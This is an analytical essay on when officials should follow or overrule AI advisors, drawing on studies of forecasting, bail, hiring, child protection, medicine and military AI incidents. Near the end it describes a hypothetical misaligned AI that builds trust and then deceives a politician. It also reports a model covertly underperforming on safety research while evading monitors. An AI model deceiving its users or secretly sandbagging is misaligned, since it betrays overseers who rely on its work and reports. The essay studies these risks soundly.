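The best evidence from real work comes from ride-hailing. *Algorithm Aversion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied drivers on a large Asian platform whose AI recommends where to go to find passengers. Drivers were less likely to follow a recommendation that conflicted with their own experience of that place and time of day. They also tended to go where other drivers went, especially when unsure. Drivers who got good results from following the recommendations became more willing to use them.

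The drivers had money at stake, unlike people who rate a hypothetical advisor. But refusing may have been sensible. The platform designed the recommendations to make the whole system more efficient, so a driver sent to a quiet district could earn less. A driver may also know, when the platform doesn't, that a particular stadium empties late. As in the rail example, the refusal could come from different goals or private information, without any distrust of the AI.

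*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) found people choosing an advisor that apparently disagreed with them. The study measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. Three AI advisors replied to each dilemma. For someone who put family first, one advisor recommended family time because being present matters. Another recommended it too, but because turning down the promotion now would leave the person free for a bigger job later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help support the family.

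People most often wanted to consult the third kind of advisor, which argued from their values but reached the opposite decision. It received 40% of the choices, about 10 percentage points more than the advisor that shared only their decision and 8 more than the one that shared both. The preference weakened when people considered using the same advisors for new tasks. People also grew more cautious as the AI gained control. They chose no advisor 12% of the time when the task was consultation and 38% of the time when the AI would act for them.

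This finding is encouraging for anyone who has to deliver an unwelcome forecast. The rail advisor's report might be better received if it began with the minister's wish to keep passengers' trust and explained why a missed June date would damage it. But the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with advice that was meant to oppose their view. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants only chose whom to consult, which is easier than acting on the advice. Finally, the study used personal dilemmas, which, unlike the rail forecast, have no outcome that can later prove the advisor right.

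### Liking the advisor and following it

A donation experiment shows that how much people like advice can be very different from how much they act on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT first, some with another participant and some with nobody.

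People rated the AI nearly a full standard deviation more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisors. Yet those who talked to the AI pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance, though the experiment can't rule out a modest effect. The amount people planned to give before the conversation strongly predicted what they finally gave.

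Maier and colleagues did not test unwelcome advice, because almost no advisor, AI or human, openly challenged the person's plans. The AI affirmed those plans in 87% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 47%. When the AI suggested a donation, the amount averaged about £37, nearly the same as the human advisors' suggestions. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the entire £97 to charity all 20 times. An advisor that adapts this much to its listeners gives them little reason to change their plans, a problem that experiments on sycophantic models examine more directly.

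The ratings are still a warning to institutions that survey their staff about a new AI system. Officials may call it rational and trustworthy and then decide exactly as they would have without it. Recording their estimates before and after they read its forecasts would be more informative.

### The missing experiment

To find out whether people distrust algorithms only when they disagree with them, researchers have to vary separately whether advice is welcome and whether it comes from a person or a machine. Suppose people give welcome advice a weight of 0.5 from either source. If they give unwelcome advice a weight of 0.2 from either source, they dislike disagreement regardless of where it comes from. If they give unwelcome advice a weight of 0.2 from a person but 0.1 from a machine, they discount disagreement more when it comes from a machine.

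Very few studies have a design that could show this.

| Study | Compares human and machine advice | Separates advice that fits people's views from advice that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Maier and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Selten and colleagues | No | Yes, by officers' intuition |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes, by drivers' experience |
| Park and colleagues | No | Yes, by measured values |
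| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Yes | Yes, by ethnic stereotype |

Only Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did both, and they found no significant difference between algorithm and expert. That favours the view that people resist advice they disagree with, whoever gives it, but one result about stereotypes of teachers is not enough to settle the question for ministers and railways.

Even this study doesn't separate what people want from what they believe. The police officers and drivers resisted advice that contradicted their beliefs, and some of that resistance is rational. As the earlier calculations showed, officials who sincerely think a delay is unlikely should trust an advisor of uncertain quality a little less after it predicts one. This reasoning doesn't justify a minister who rejects the forecast while privately expecting a delay.

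An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same project file and the same warning, and promising a bonus to a randomly chosen half of them if the line opens on time. The groups would have the same evidence and differ only in what they hoped for, so if those promised the bonus gave the warning less weight, hope would be the reason. Repeating the experiment with a human advisor would show whether hope makes people discount a machine's warning more than a person's. None of the studies in the table did this.

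### From individuals to organisations

Nearly all of these studies look at one person making one choice, but an organisation can go wrong before anyone reaches that point. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) distinguishes an organisation's decision to buy an AI tool, a professional's decision to consult it, and how far the professional then relies on its answers. Weight on advice measures only the last. Participants in an experiment see the advice whether they want it or not, whereas most intelligence analysts apparently never opened their prediction market.

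Yu and Talwalkar's team interviewed 16 people who worked in American medicine, law, journalism and public services, or who studied those professions closely. Several worried about having to answer for a decision afterwards, a concern that hardly arises in a laboratory. One, from the public sector, said people can offer various justifications when a human makes a mistake, but "if the algorithm makes a mistake, it is harder to explain". A defence lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but can't question a risk score. An official with these worries might reject a forecast they privately believe, and trusting the algorithm's accuracy more wouldn't change that. The interviews can't show how common this is.

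Older surveys summarised by Dietvorst and colleagues at least show that the problem exists outside the laboratory. Sanders and Manrodt surveyed 240 firms in 2003 and found that many did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made smaller or fewer errors, though they may also have been better run in other ways. In a 2009 survey of 183 clinical psychologists, only 31% used algorithms to make predictions about patients.

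Organisations can also magnify individual reactions. Ride-hailing drivers copied each other when they were unsure, and officials with an unfamiliar AI forecast may do the same. If the first director to read it calls it nonsense, the next five may agree without looking closely. The minister will then hear that six experienced people doubt the forecast, although only one has examined it. Asking each director for a written estimate before the meeting would show whether they had reached that view independently.

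## Do human overrides make decisions better or worse?

Even if six directors independently examine a forecast and reject it, they can be wrong to overrule it. Studies of real overrides give mixed results. Hiring managers and most bail judges did worse when they overruled a prediction tool, while child-protection workers often did well. The people who overruled well usually seem to have known something that the tool didn't.

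### How often the advisor wins a disagreement

Suppose an advisor answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability a, an official does so with probability h, and their errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The advisor is the one who is right in this share of their disagreements:

advisor's share = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

If the advisor is right 85% of the time and the officials 70%, the advisor is right and the official wrong on 25.5 questions in 100, and the reverse is true on 10.5. The advisor is therefore right on 25.5 of the 36 questions that only one of them gets right, which is the 71% mentioned earlier.

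Errors are rarely independent, since the advisor and the officials may have read the same misleading progress report. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong when their errors are correlated:

chance that both are wrong = (1 − a)(1 − h) + ρ√[a(1 − a)h(1 − h)]

The correlation ρ is zero if the two make errors independently and positive if they tend to err on the same questions. The table shows what happens to the disagreements in 100 questions.

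| Correlation of errors | Only the advisor is right | Only the official is right | Advisor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.28 (never wrong together) | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| 0 (independent) | 25.5 | 10.5 | 71% |
| 0.3 | 20.6 | 5.6 | 79% |
| 0.64 (official shares all the advisor's errors) | 15 | 0 | 100% |

The advisor answers 15 more questions correctly than the official, so it is always right in 15 more of their disagreements. The more errors they share, the less often they disagree, and the official is wrong in a larger share of the disagreements that remain. Even if they never err on the same question, the advisor is right in two-thirds of their disagreements.

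An official who overrides the advisor at every disagreement will therefore lose accuracy. Overriding improves accuracy only if the official picks the right disagreements, which private information can make possible. Suppose the errors are independent, and in 8 of the 36 disagreements the official knows a fact that the advisor lacks, such as a contractor's bankruptcy. If the official is right in 6 of those 8 and overrides only in those 8, they answer 89 questions correctly together, compared with 85 for the advisor alone. If the official also overrides in the other 28 disagreements, the score falls to 70, the same as the official working alone.

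Guo and colleagues point out that a conversation can also produce an answer that neither side started with. This arithmetic leaves that possibility out.

### Adjusting sales forecasts

It is easiest to tell whether real officials disagree with an advisor in the right cases when its forecast and theirs are both on record and the outcome doesn't depend much on which one people followed. Sales forecasting comes close to meeting these conditions. In many supply-chain companies, software produces a first forecast of demand and planners then adjust it, in theory to allow for unusual events such as a promotion.

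*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. On average, planners' adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often made forecasts worse. This is probably because planners usually have a definite reason to double a forecast but may just be tinkering when they add 3%.

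Upward adjustments were also much less likely than downward ones to improve accuracy, and they more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales. A rail official who lowers the estimated chance of delay from 80% to 75% because the project feels healthier should worry both because the change is small and because it is in the direction the official hopes for.

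In *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an earlier report on four supply-chain companies, Fildes and Goodwin (2007) asked forecasters whether accuracy would suffer if they made half as many adjustments and spent the time saved chatting with colleagues.

### The applicants nobody hired

A firm can't evaluate its hiring decisions in the same way. If a manager ignores a job test and hires an applicant with a lower score, the firm learns how that person performs but not how the rejected applicant would have performed.

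*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) compared managers at 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to an earlier version of the paper, the test reached 131 locations at different times, so the researchers could compare locations that already had it with those that didn't have it yet. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer. *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, an article in the recruitment publication ERE, gives the sample as 300,000 hires.

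Managers were free to overrule the test. Among managers with similar applicant pools, those who seemed to overrule it more often made worse hires on average. Their hires should have been better, or at least no worse, if they had mostly overruled the test because they had noticed something valuable in an applicant. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled it because they were biased or mistaken.

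This is evidence against letting managers overrule a test freely in the hope that they know best, but it doesn't prove that every exception was a mistake. Managers who make many exceptions may be worse at hiring for other reasons, and some may have preferred a hard worker who would leave early to a mediocre one who would stay.

### Bail judges

The problem of unseen outcomes is more serious in bail decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, with the help of an algorithm that estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. If the judge rejects a recommendation to release, the defendant stays in jail and nobody learns whether the judge was right. Looking only at released defendants would be misleading, because judges presumably detain the people who worry them most.

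Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where defendants get a judge more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants, so researchers can use the outcomes of people the lenient judges released to estimate what would have happened to some of the people the strict judges detained.

For example, suppose that judges who release 80% of defendants with low risk scores find that 12% of those released commit misconduct, while judges who release 90% find that 14% do. Extending the trend to 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 16% if the algorithm released all low-risk defendants. The estimate depends on the trend continuing, so the researchers tried several ways of extending it and got similar results. Without random assignment, they could have concluded only that somewhere from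 0% to 98% of the judges were doing worse than the algorithm, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. This separates disagreement about goals from disagreement about facts. A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends, but ranks their risks the same way, gets the same score as the algorithm.

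On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ten percent of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups probably differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges attached far more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also put too much weight on out-of-state addresses, and they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

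A court would have trouble identifying the better judges without a study like this one, because their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The researchers suggest that a single rule for all judges may be a mistake, since most would do better to follow the algorithm but a few would do worse.

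A rail ministry can't copy this method, because it opens too few lines and doesn't assign them to ministers at random. It can still record its own forecast and the advisor's and score both, as the sales researchers did, as long as its decision doesn't change the outcome, as it would if postponing an opening led the contractors to slow down. For small, frequent decisions, such as which signals to inspect first, the ministry could follow the advisor in a randomly chosen half of cases and its own staff in the rest, then compare the results.

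### Child-protection workers

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study what people do when a tool is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline had to decide which reports to investigate, and in August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most of the reports they received. Because of the fault, the tool sometimes read zeros in place of the actual values in a family's records, so workers saw some scores that were too high or too low.

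The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had also heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* notes in its summary of the study that the correct information was still in the county's data systems. A worker could therefore see that a low score didn't fit a family with a long record, without knowing that the software had failed.

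Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones, so the workers seldom faced a badly wrong recommendation. The study measured how workers responded to the errors but did not show that their overrides made children safer.

A randomised trial came closer to measuring that. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, worked with a child-protection agency where teams of about five people decide which reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of the 4,681 children in the trial, the teams could consult a score that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Children in that group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated no more families than before.

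The teams didn't achieve this by following the score mechanically or by investigating more of the high-scoring children. Their notes suggest they paid more attention to who had custody and what had recently changed in the family. The algorithm had no access to the new allegation, but its score summarised the family's past, which may have left the teams more time to think about the allegation. The benefits were concentrated in complicated cases.

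Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They couldn't test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible, and the estimate is less certain than the trial's main result. The comparison also partly reflects different goals. The algorithm predicted foster care, while the workers also had to judge whether an investigation would help, since a child at high risk may gain nothing from another visit.

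### Doctors and newer AI models

These studies all concern narrow prediction tools that turn a fixed set of data into a score or a sales forecast. Users can often tell what such a tool has left out. A current AI model can read a whole case file, answer questions about it and argue for its conclusion, so human overrides of it might be better or worse than overrides of the older tools.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. In 2024, the same researchers analysed 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI, and found a similar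 gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23.

The results of combining people and AI depend heavily on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that, in the 2024 analysis, combinations beat the better party by 0.46 standard deviations when people were stronger than the AI, but fell short by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This is consistent with the weaker party having fewer chances to make a useful correction when the two disagree.

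These averages come from very different tasks, and they reflect more than the effect of overrides. A team can also do badly because someone misread good advice or accepted bad advice. A study of skin specialists separates these causes.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 doctors to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from the medical sources it cited, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The useful cases for judging overrides are the 219 in which the doctor's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

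| | Doctor gave way | Doctor held out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI was right | 110 | 61 | 171 |
| Only the doctor was right | 17 | 31 | 48 |

The AI was right in 171 of these 219 cases, or 78%. The independence formula predicts about 74%, so the doctors and the AI shared some errors. The doctors overrode the AI 92 times and were right 31 times, or 34%. They chose their overrides with some skill, since overriding at random would have made them right only 22% of the time. But they needed to be right more than half the time to gain from overriding. If they had always accepted the AI's answer, they would have been right in 171 cases instead of 141.

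The AI in this study used Llama 4 Scout, an older model that a clinic can run on its own computers. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested a stronger model. The researchers asked 101 American generalist doctors to plan treatment for six cases each, and the cases were based on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor worked on two cases without AI, two with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two with any resources they liked.

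Access to AI improved the doctors' plans, but many AI systems still scored higher when working alone. The chat transcripts contained many appropriate suggestions that the doctors had left out. If the doctors had added all of GPT-5.4's suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the advice GPT-5.4 gave them. So the doctors had useful things to contribute, but they lost more by leaving out good advice than they gained by adding their own ideas.

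Some of these omissions may not have been overrides. Doctors who used the AI averaged fewer than two rounds of messages with it per case, and may have skimmed the replies. The automatic scoring was also strict about steps that a doctor implied but didn't write down.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an earlier trial with 50 doctors that found a similar gap. Doctors with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, and doctors without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

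*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports one exception, a trial in which students with a model made more accurate diagnoses than either the students or the model alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies up to June 2025. Their estimate of AI's effect on diagnostic accuracy was compatible with either a large gain or a large loss.

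The larger and more recent evidence suggests that the pattern from the older tools still holds. People usually do better with AI than without it, but when the AI is more accurate than they are, they tend to lose accuracy by keeping their own answers. Most of these experiments use test cases with known answers, which avoids the problem of unseen outcomes but also removes much of what a doctor would learn by meeting the patient.

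### Finding a flaw or knowing a fact

In the successful overrides, people had a specific fact that the tool lacked, like the observer who knows about the professor's broken leg. The hotline workers could see records that the faulty score had missed, the child-protection teams knew about the new allegation, and the best judges seem to have made good use of what they learned about defendants' health and finances. The evidence about the judges is weaker because the researchers inferred much of this from patterns in their decisions and a survey.

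An extra fact isn't enough if it has little bearing on the outcome, as may be true of the contractor's night shift. The weaker judges had access to the same kind of extra information as the better ones, and it made their decisions worse.

The skin specialists' results suggest that officials should be cautious about overriding an advisor just because they find a flaw in its argument. In 56 of the 92 cases in which the specialists kept their own answer over the AI's, they had judged that none of the AI's citations supported its answer. They were right in 23 of those 56 cases (41%), compared with 22% of the cases in which a citation did seem to support the AI. Even in those 56 cases, they would have done better by accepting the AI's answer. An advisor can give poor reasons for a correct answer, so a flaw in its reasoning is weaker evidence than a fact that points to a different conclusion.

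The results from Chanda and colleagues also show why officials should keep checking. Doctors who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer, but in only 2 of 25 when none did. These numbers are small, and the study did not vary the quality of the citations experimentally.

Overrides based on general discomfort have the worst record. The judges who grew stricter after hearing about somebody else's crime had learned almost nothing about the defendant, and the sales planners' upward adjustments seem to reflect hope more than knowledge. An experienced engineer's unease may still come from something real that the engineer can't yet put into words, so it is a good reason to visit the site or call the contractor before deciding. If that turns up nothing, the ministry should normally keep the advisor's forecast.

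Useful facts that a model has missed may become rarer as AI models read more of the file, though a private call from a contractor who is about to go bankrupt still won't be in it. The missed facts will also be harder to identify. A worker can check the list of inputs to a simple risk score, but to find out whether a language model has missed a fact, the ministry may have to give it the fact and see whether the forecast changes.

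## When is an institution right to refuse its advisor's conclusion?

An institution may be right to refuse its advisor's conclusion even when it knows of no fact the advisor has missed. The decision may depend on values, the advisor may never have earned the institution's trust, or the advisor may be serving somebody else's goals. These reasons can hold even if the advisor is usually right when the two disagree. They are also easy to abuse, because a minister can give any of them without producing new facts.

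### What makes the advisor boss?

Suppose the rail advisor goes beyond its forecast and recommends postponing the opening. Its recommendation combines the 80% chance of delay with a judgment about what moving the date would cost. In the earlier example, moving the date cost £3 million and saved £4 million if the line was late, so moving it made sense if the chance of delay was above 75%. A minister who gives more weight to the businesses that have planned around June might put the cost at £3.5 million. That raises the threshold to 87.5%, so the minister should keep the date. The minister has refused the recommendation without disputing the forecast, and the advisor's record on opening dates can't show which valuation is right.

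*Democratic Authority* (Estlund, 2007) gives a philosophical defence of the minister's right to refuse an advisor's conclusion. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to command: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls this mistake the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, but most citizens have never consented to anyone's rule.

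Estlund argues that political power therefore needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept. He excludes crazy or vicious views, but not every mistaken one. Even if the pope knows God's will, atheists can reasonably doubt it, so Catholic doctrine can't justify coercing them. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan at Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied the test to giving economists more votes. Citizens can reasonably worry that educated people share a bias that nobody has yet thought to look for. That worry seems at least as reasonable about an AI system that a private company trained, especially since the CSIS audit found that some models leaned towards escalation.

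Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best", if true, is a better answer than "because there are more of us", and that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert helps people only if they can identify the expert, and understand what the expert requires, more reliably than they can judge the question themselves. He doubts that citizens who disagree about a great deal can usually do this, or that they would all choose the same expert. A published record makes reliable experts much easier to identify, as it does in forecasting hurricane tracks, but nobody has a comparable record on whether to go to war.

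But Estlund's argument doesn't let a minister ignore the forecast. He points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a coin flip would be as good as an election. Elections and juries have authority partly because they tend to do better than chance. A jailer wouldn't have the same reason to respect the verdict of a jury that chose at random, but should respect a real jury's verdict even when it is mistaken, because a trial, with its evidence and cross-examination, is a fairly good way to find out who is guilty.

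In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) goes further and argues that incompetent decisions wrong the people who have to live with them. He holds that anyone who imposes high-stakes decisions on others by force must be competent and decide competently. One of his examples, retold in Practical Ethics' *Who Should be Allowed to Vote?*, is a jury that convicts a defendant out of prejudice. The jurors had the right to decide, but they still wronged the defendant.

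Brennan uses the principle to argue against universal suffrage, which is much more controversial than applying it to ministers. Econlib's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes his answer to the question about bosses. He claims only that incompetence is a reason to withhold power, not that competence earns anyone power. So passengers have a legitimate complaint against a minister who refuses to read the forecast, and it might justify replacing the minister, but it wouldn't justify letting the software set the date.

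The minister may therefore decide how much a broken promise matters, but winning an election doesn't change the chance of delay. The ministry can also check whether values are the real reason for refusing. At an 80% chance of delay, keeping the June date makes sense only if moving it would cost more than £3.2 million. The minister can put a figure for that cost in writing, and the ministry can value a delay the same way on the next line, even if a political opponent promised that line.

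### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about how much people should let AI decide. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which develops Claude, think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems and in many cases should. By Mills's account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think it would be irrational, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI had proved better at preventing disasters.

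Mills relied on unnamed people for the views inside the company, but Amodei had earlier spoken on the record. In February he told the New York Times that people will "really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake. But he also expects "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", including some where people would make worse decisions than AI.

Executives at other companies objected without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

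Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that neither efficiency nor security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they were building much the same products, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him. Anthropic told Axios that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that Amodei's post did not address his previous remarks.

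Castro suggests that the executives may disagree less than their rhetoric implies. Amodei's main complaint was that Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Almost everyone in a car wants to avoid a crash, so if self-driving cars crash less, there is little left to argue about. People do disagree about what governments should aim for, so anyone who argues that it is irrational to refuse an AI's conclusions there has to answer Estlund's question.

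Life-critical decisions can fall on either side of Amodei's line, though. Software that brakes a train before a collision is completing a task. Dividing a safety budget between two ageing railway lines may also save lives, but software that does this is choosing whose lives to save. The ministry can give up its veto over the brakes much more comfortably than its veto over the budget.

### Trust without a record

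A general or a minister may also be right to refuse a conclusion when the advisor has a reputation but no record that anyone can check. Rhombus Power, a Californian company that sells AI tools to the US military, says its platform predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Fortune (2024) repeated as fact that the company predicted the invasion four months ahead with 80% certainty.

The claim varied. *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, an investigation that the Project On Government Oversight published in October 2026, quotes the chief executive, Anshu Roy, saying that the platform forecast the attack "months in advance almost to the day". In a letter to Ukraine's defence minister, Roy called it "accurate within 12 hours". Both statements describe a much more precise forecast than an 80% chance of an invasion.

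POGO reviewed emails and military assessments, spoke to former employees and officials, and concluded that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it advertised. Staff from at least one military command believed the company was using its relationships with senior leaders to hide the product's failures. A former vice president has sued Rhombus, accusing it of mishandling classified information to make its products look more capable. The company says an outside law firm found no evidence to corroborate those allegations. Federal News Network's *Did a well-connected defense AI company mislead military commands* (2026) covered the story in November. By then, Rhombus had a contract worth up to $200 million.

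Even if the Ukraine forecast was exactly as Roy described it, one success is weak evidence. A company that put an 80% chance on each of ten wars, only one of which happened, could truthfully advertise that one. Its Brier score would be 0.58, far worse than if it had given every war a 50% chance. A buyer needs the whole list of forecasts, with their dates and probabilities. Until the company supplies that list, a general can reasonably ignore the system, even if it later turns out to be good. The buyer also needs people who can check the list, and War on the Rocks argues that the US defense department can't independently verify what its AI vendors deliver.

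In the spring of 2026, American officers nearly acted on an analysis without knowing that AI had produced it. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to Ynet's summary, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

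Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report and found the error. They called off the operation, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) also reported. One of CNN's four anonymous sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

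The officials were right to refuse the conclusion, but they were lucky to have checked it. They trusted the format, which didn't show how the analyst had reached the conclusion. A report of something so rare and dangerous deserved a check whoever wrote it, as the earlier calculations showed, and labeling the manifest as read by a chatbot might have prompted one sooner. Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers worried that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

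False reports can also make officers doubt true ones. Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, warned in August that hostile users of simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information (Defense One, 2026). A false report from inside the command could easily do the same.

Much less is clear about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla puts the deaths at 150, including 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing American officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

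*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike on the school in Minab. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. These statements don't establish whether the software selected the school or whether somebody overruled it, so the strike is not yet evidence that officers should have refused an AI's conclusion.

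### An advisor that is honest until it matters

A good record shows that an advisor can be accurate, but not that it always will be. Researchers call an AI system misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users didn't intend. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such a system could mislead people without behaving like a salesman, by first being very useful for so long that they had every reason to trust it.

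In the essay's example, a politician dismisses an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, and the state ends up paying $40 million for emergency repairs. The politician learns to listen to the AI, which later falsely reports that a longtime human advisor is secretly disloyal. A think tank's report and many emails from constituents seem to confirm the accusation, but much of this evidence comes from the same AI. The politician believes the accusation because the AI's earlier surprising claims were true.

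The ministry can't protect itself from this by tracking the advisor's accuracy. Suppose it thinks there is a 1% chance that the advisor is compromised, either because it is misaligned or because somebody has tampered with it. Suppose also that a compromised advisor would forecast honestly until something important came up. Fifty accurate forecasts are equally likely from a sound advisor and a compromised one. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the chance that the advisor is compromised stays at 1% however many such forecasts the ministry checks.

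A particular conclusion can still change the estimated chance that the advisor is compromised. Perhaps a compromised advisor would be 50% likely to recommend dismissing the engineer who audits it, while a sound one would be only 2% likely to do so. Because a compromised advisor is 25 times as likely to make this recommendation, receiving it raises the chance that the advisor is compromised from 1% to about 20%. The forecast of a late opening should raise that chance very little, unless somebody would profit from a false forecast.

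One objection discussed in the essay is that people are too stubborn to be talked into things they don't want to believe. The essay argues that the AI's usefulness would give them a strong incentive to believe it, and that the AI could fit its claims to what they already think. Another objection is that somebody would expose the lie. According to the essay, the correction might never reach a politician whose AI decides what to show them, though rival AI systems could help if people set them up to check each other. The rivals might collude, or their disagreement might only confuse the politician. Officials could instead distrust all AI advice, but the essay argues that they would fall behind competitors who work faster by trusting it.

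Another objection is that human experts are often misaligned too. They exaggerate threats in their own field and have political loyalties, yet democracies have coped. This is reassuring as long as leaders can follow the argument and consult rival advisors, but less so if leaders come to defer to AI on nearly every question. The essay also assumes an AI that does every remote job better than people and is trying hard to deceive them. It gives no evidence that current AI advisors are trying to deceive anyone.

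OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a current model, did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. An open refusal would often have been better, because the researchers would at least have known to look for help elsewhere.

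The finding shows that a model's effort can depend on how people describe the work, which an average score would hide. It concerns research tasks, so it doesn't show that a rail advisor would skew its forecasts. The ministry could test for this with finished projects. It could describe the same line as a commuter service in one file and a military supply route in another, and see whether the forecasts are equally accurate.

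### Keeping the off switch

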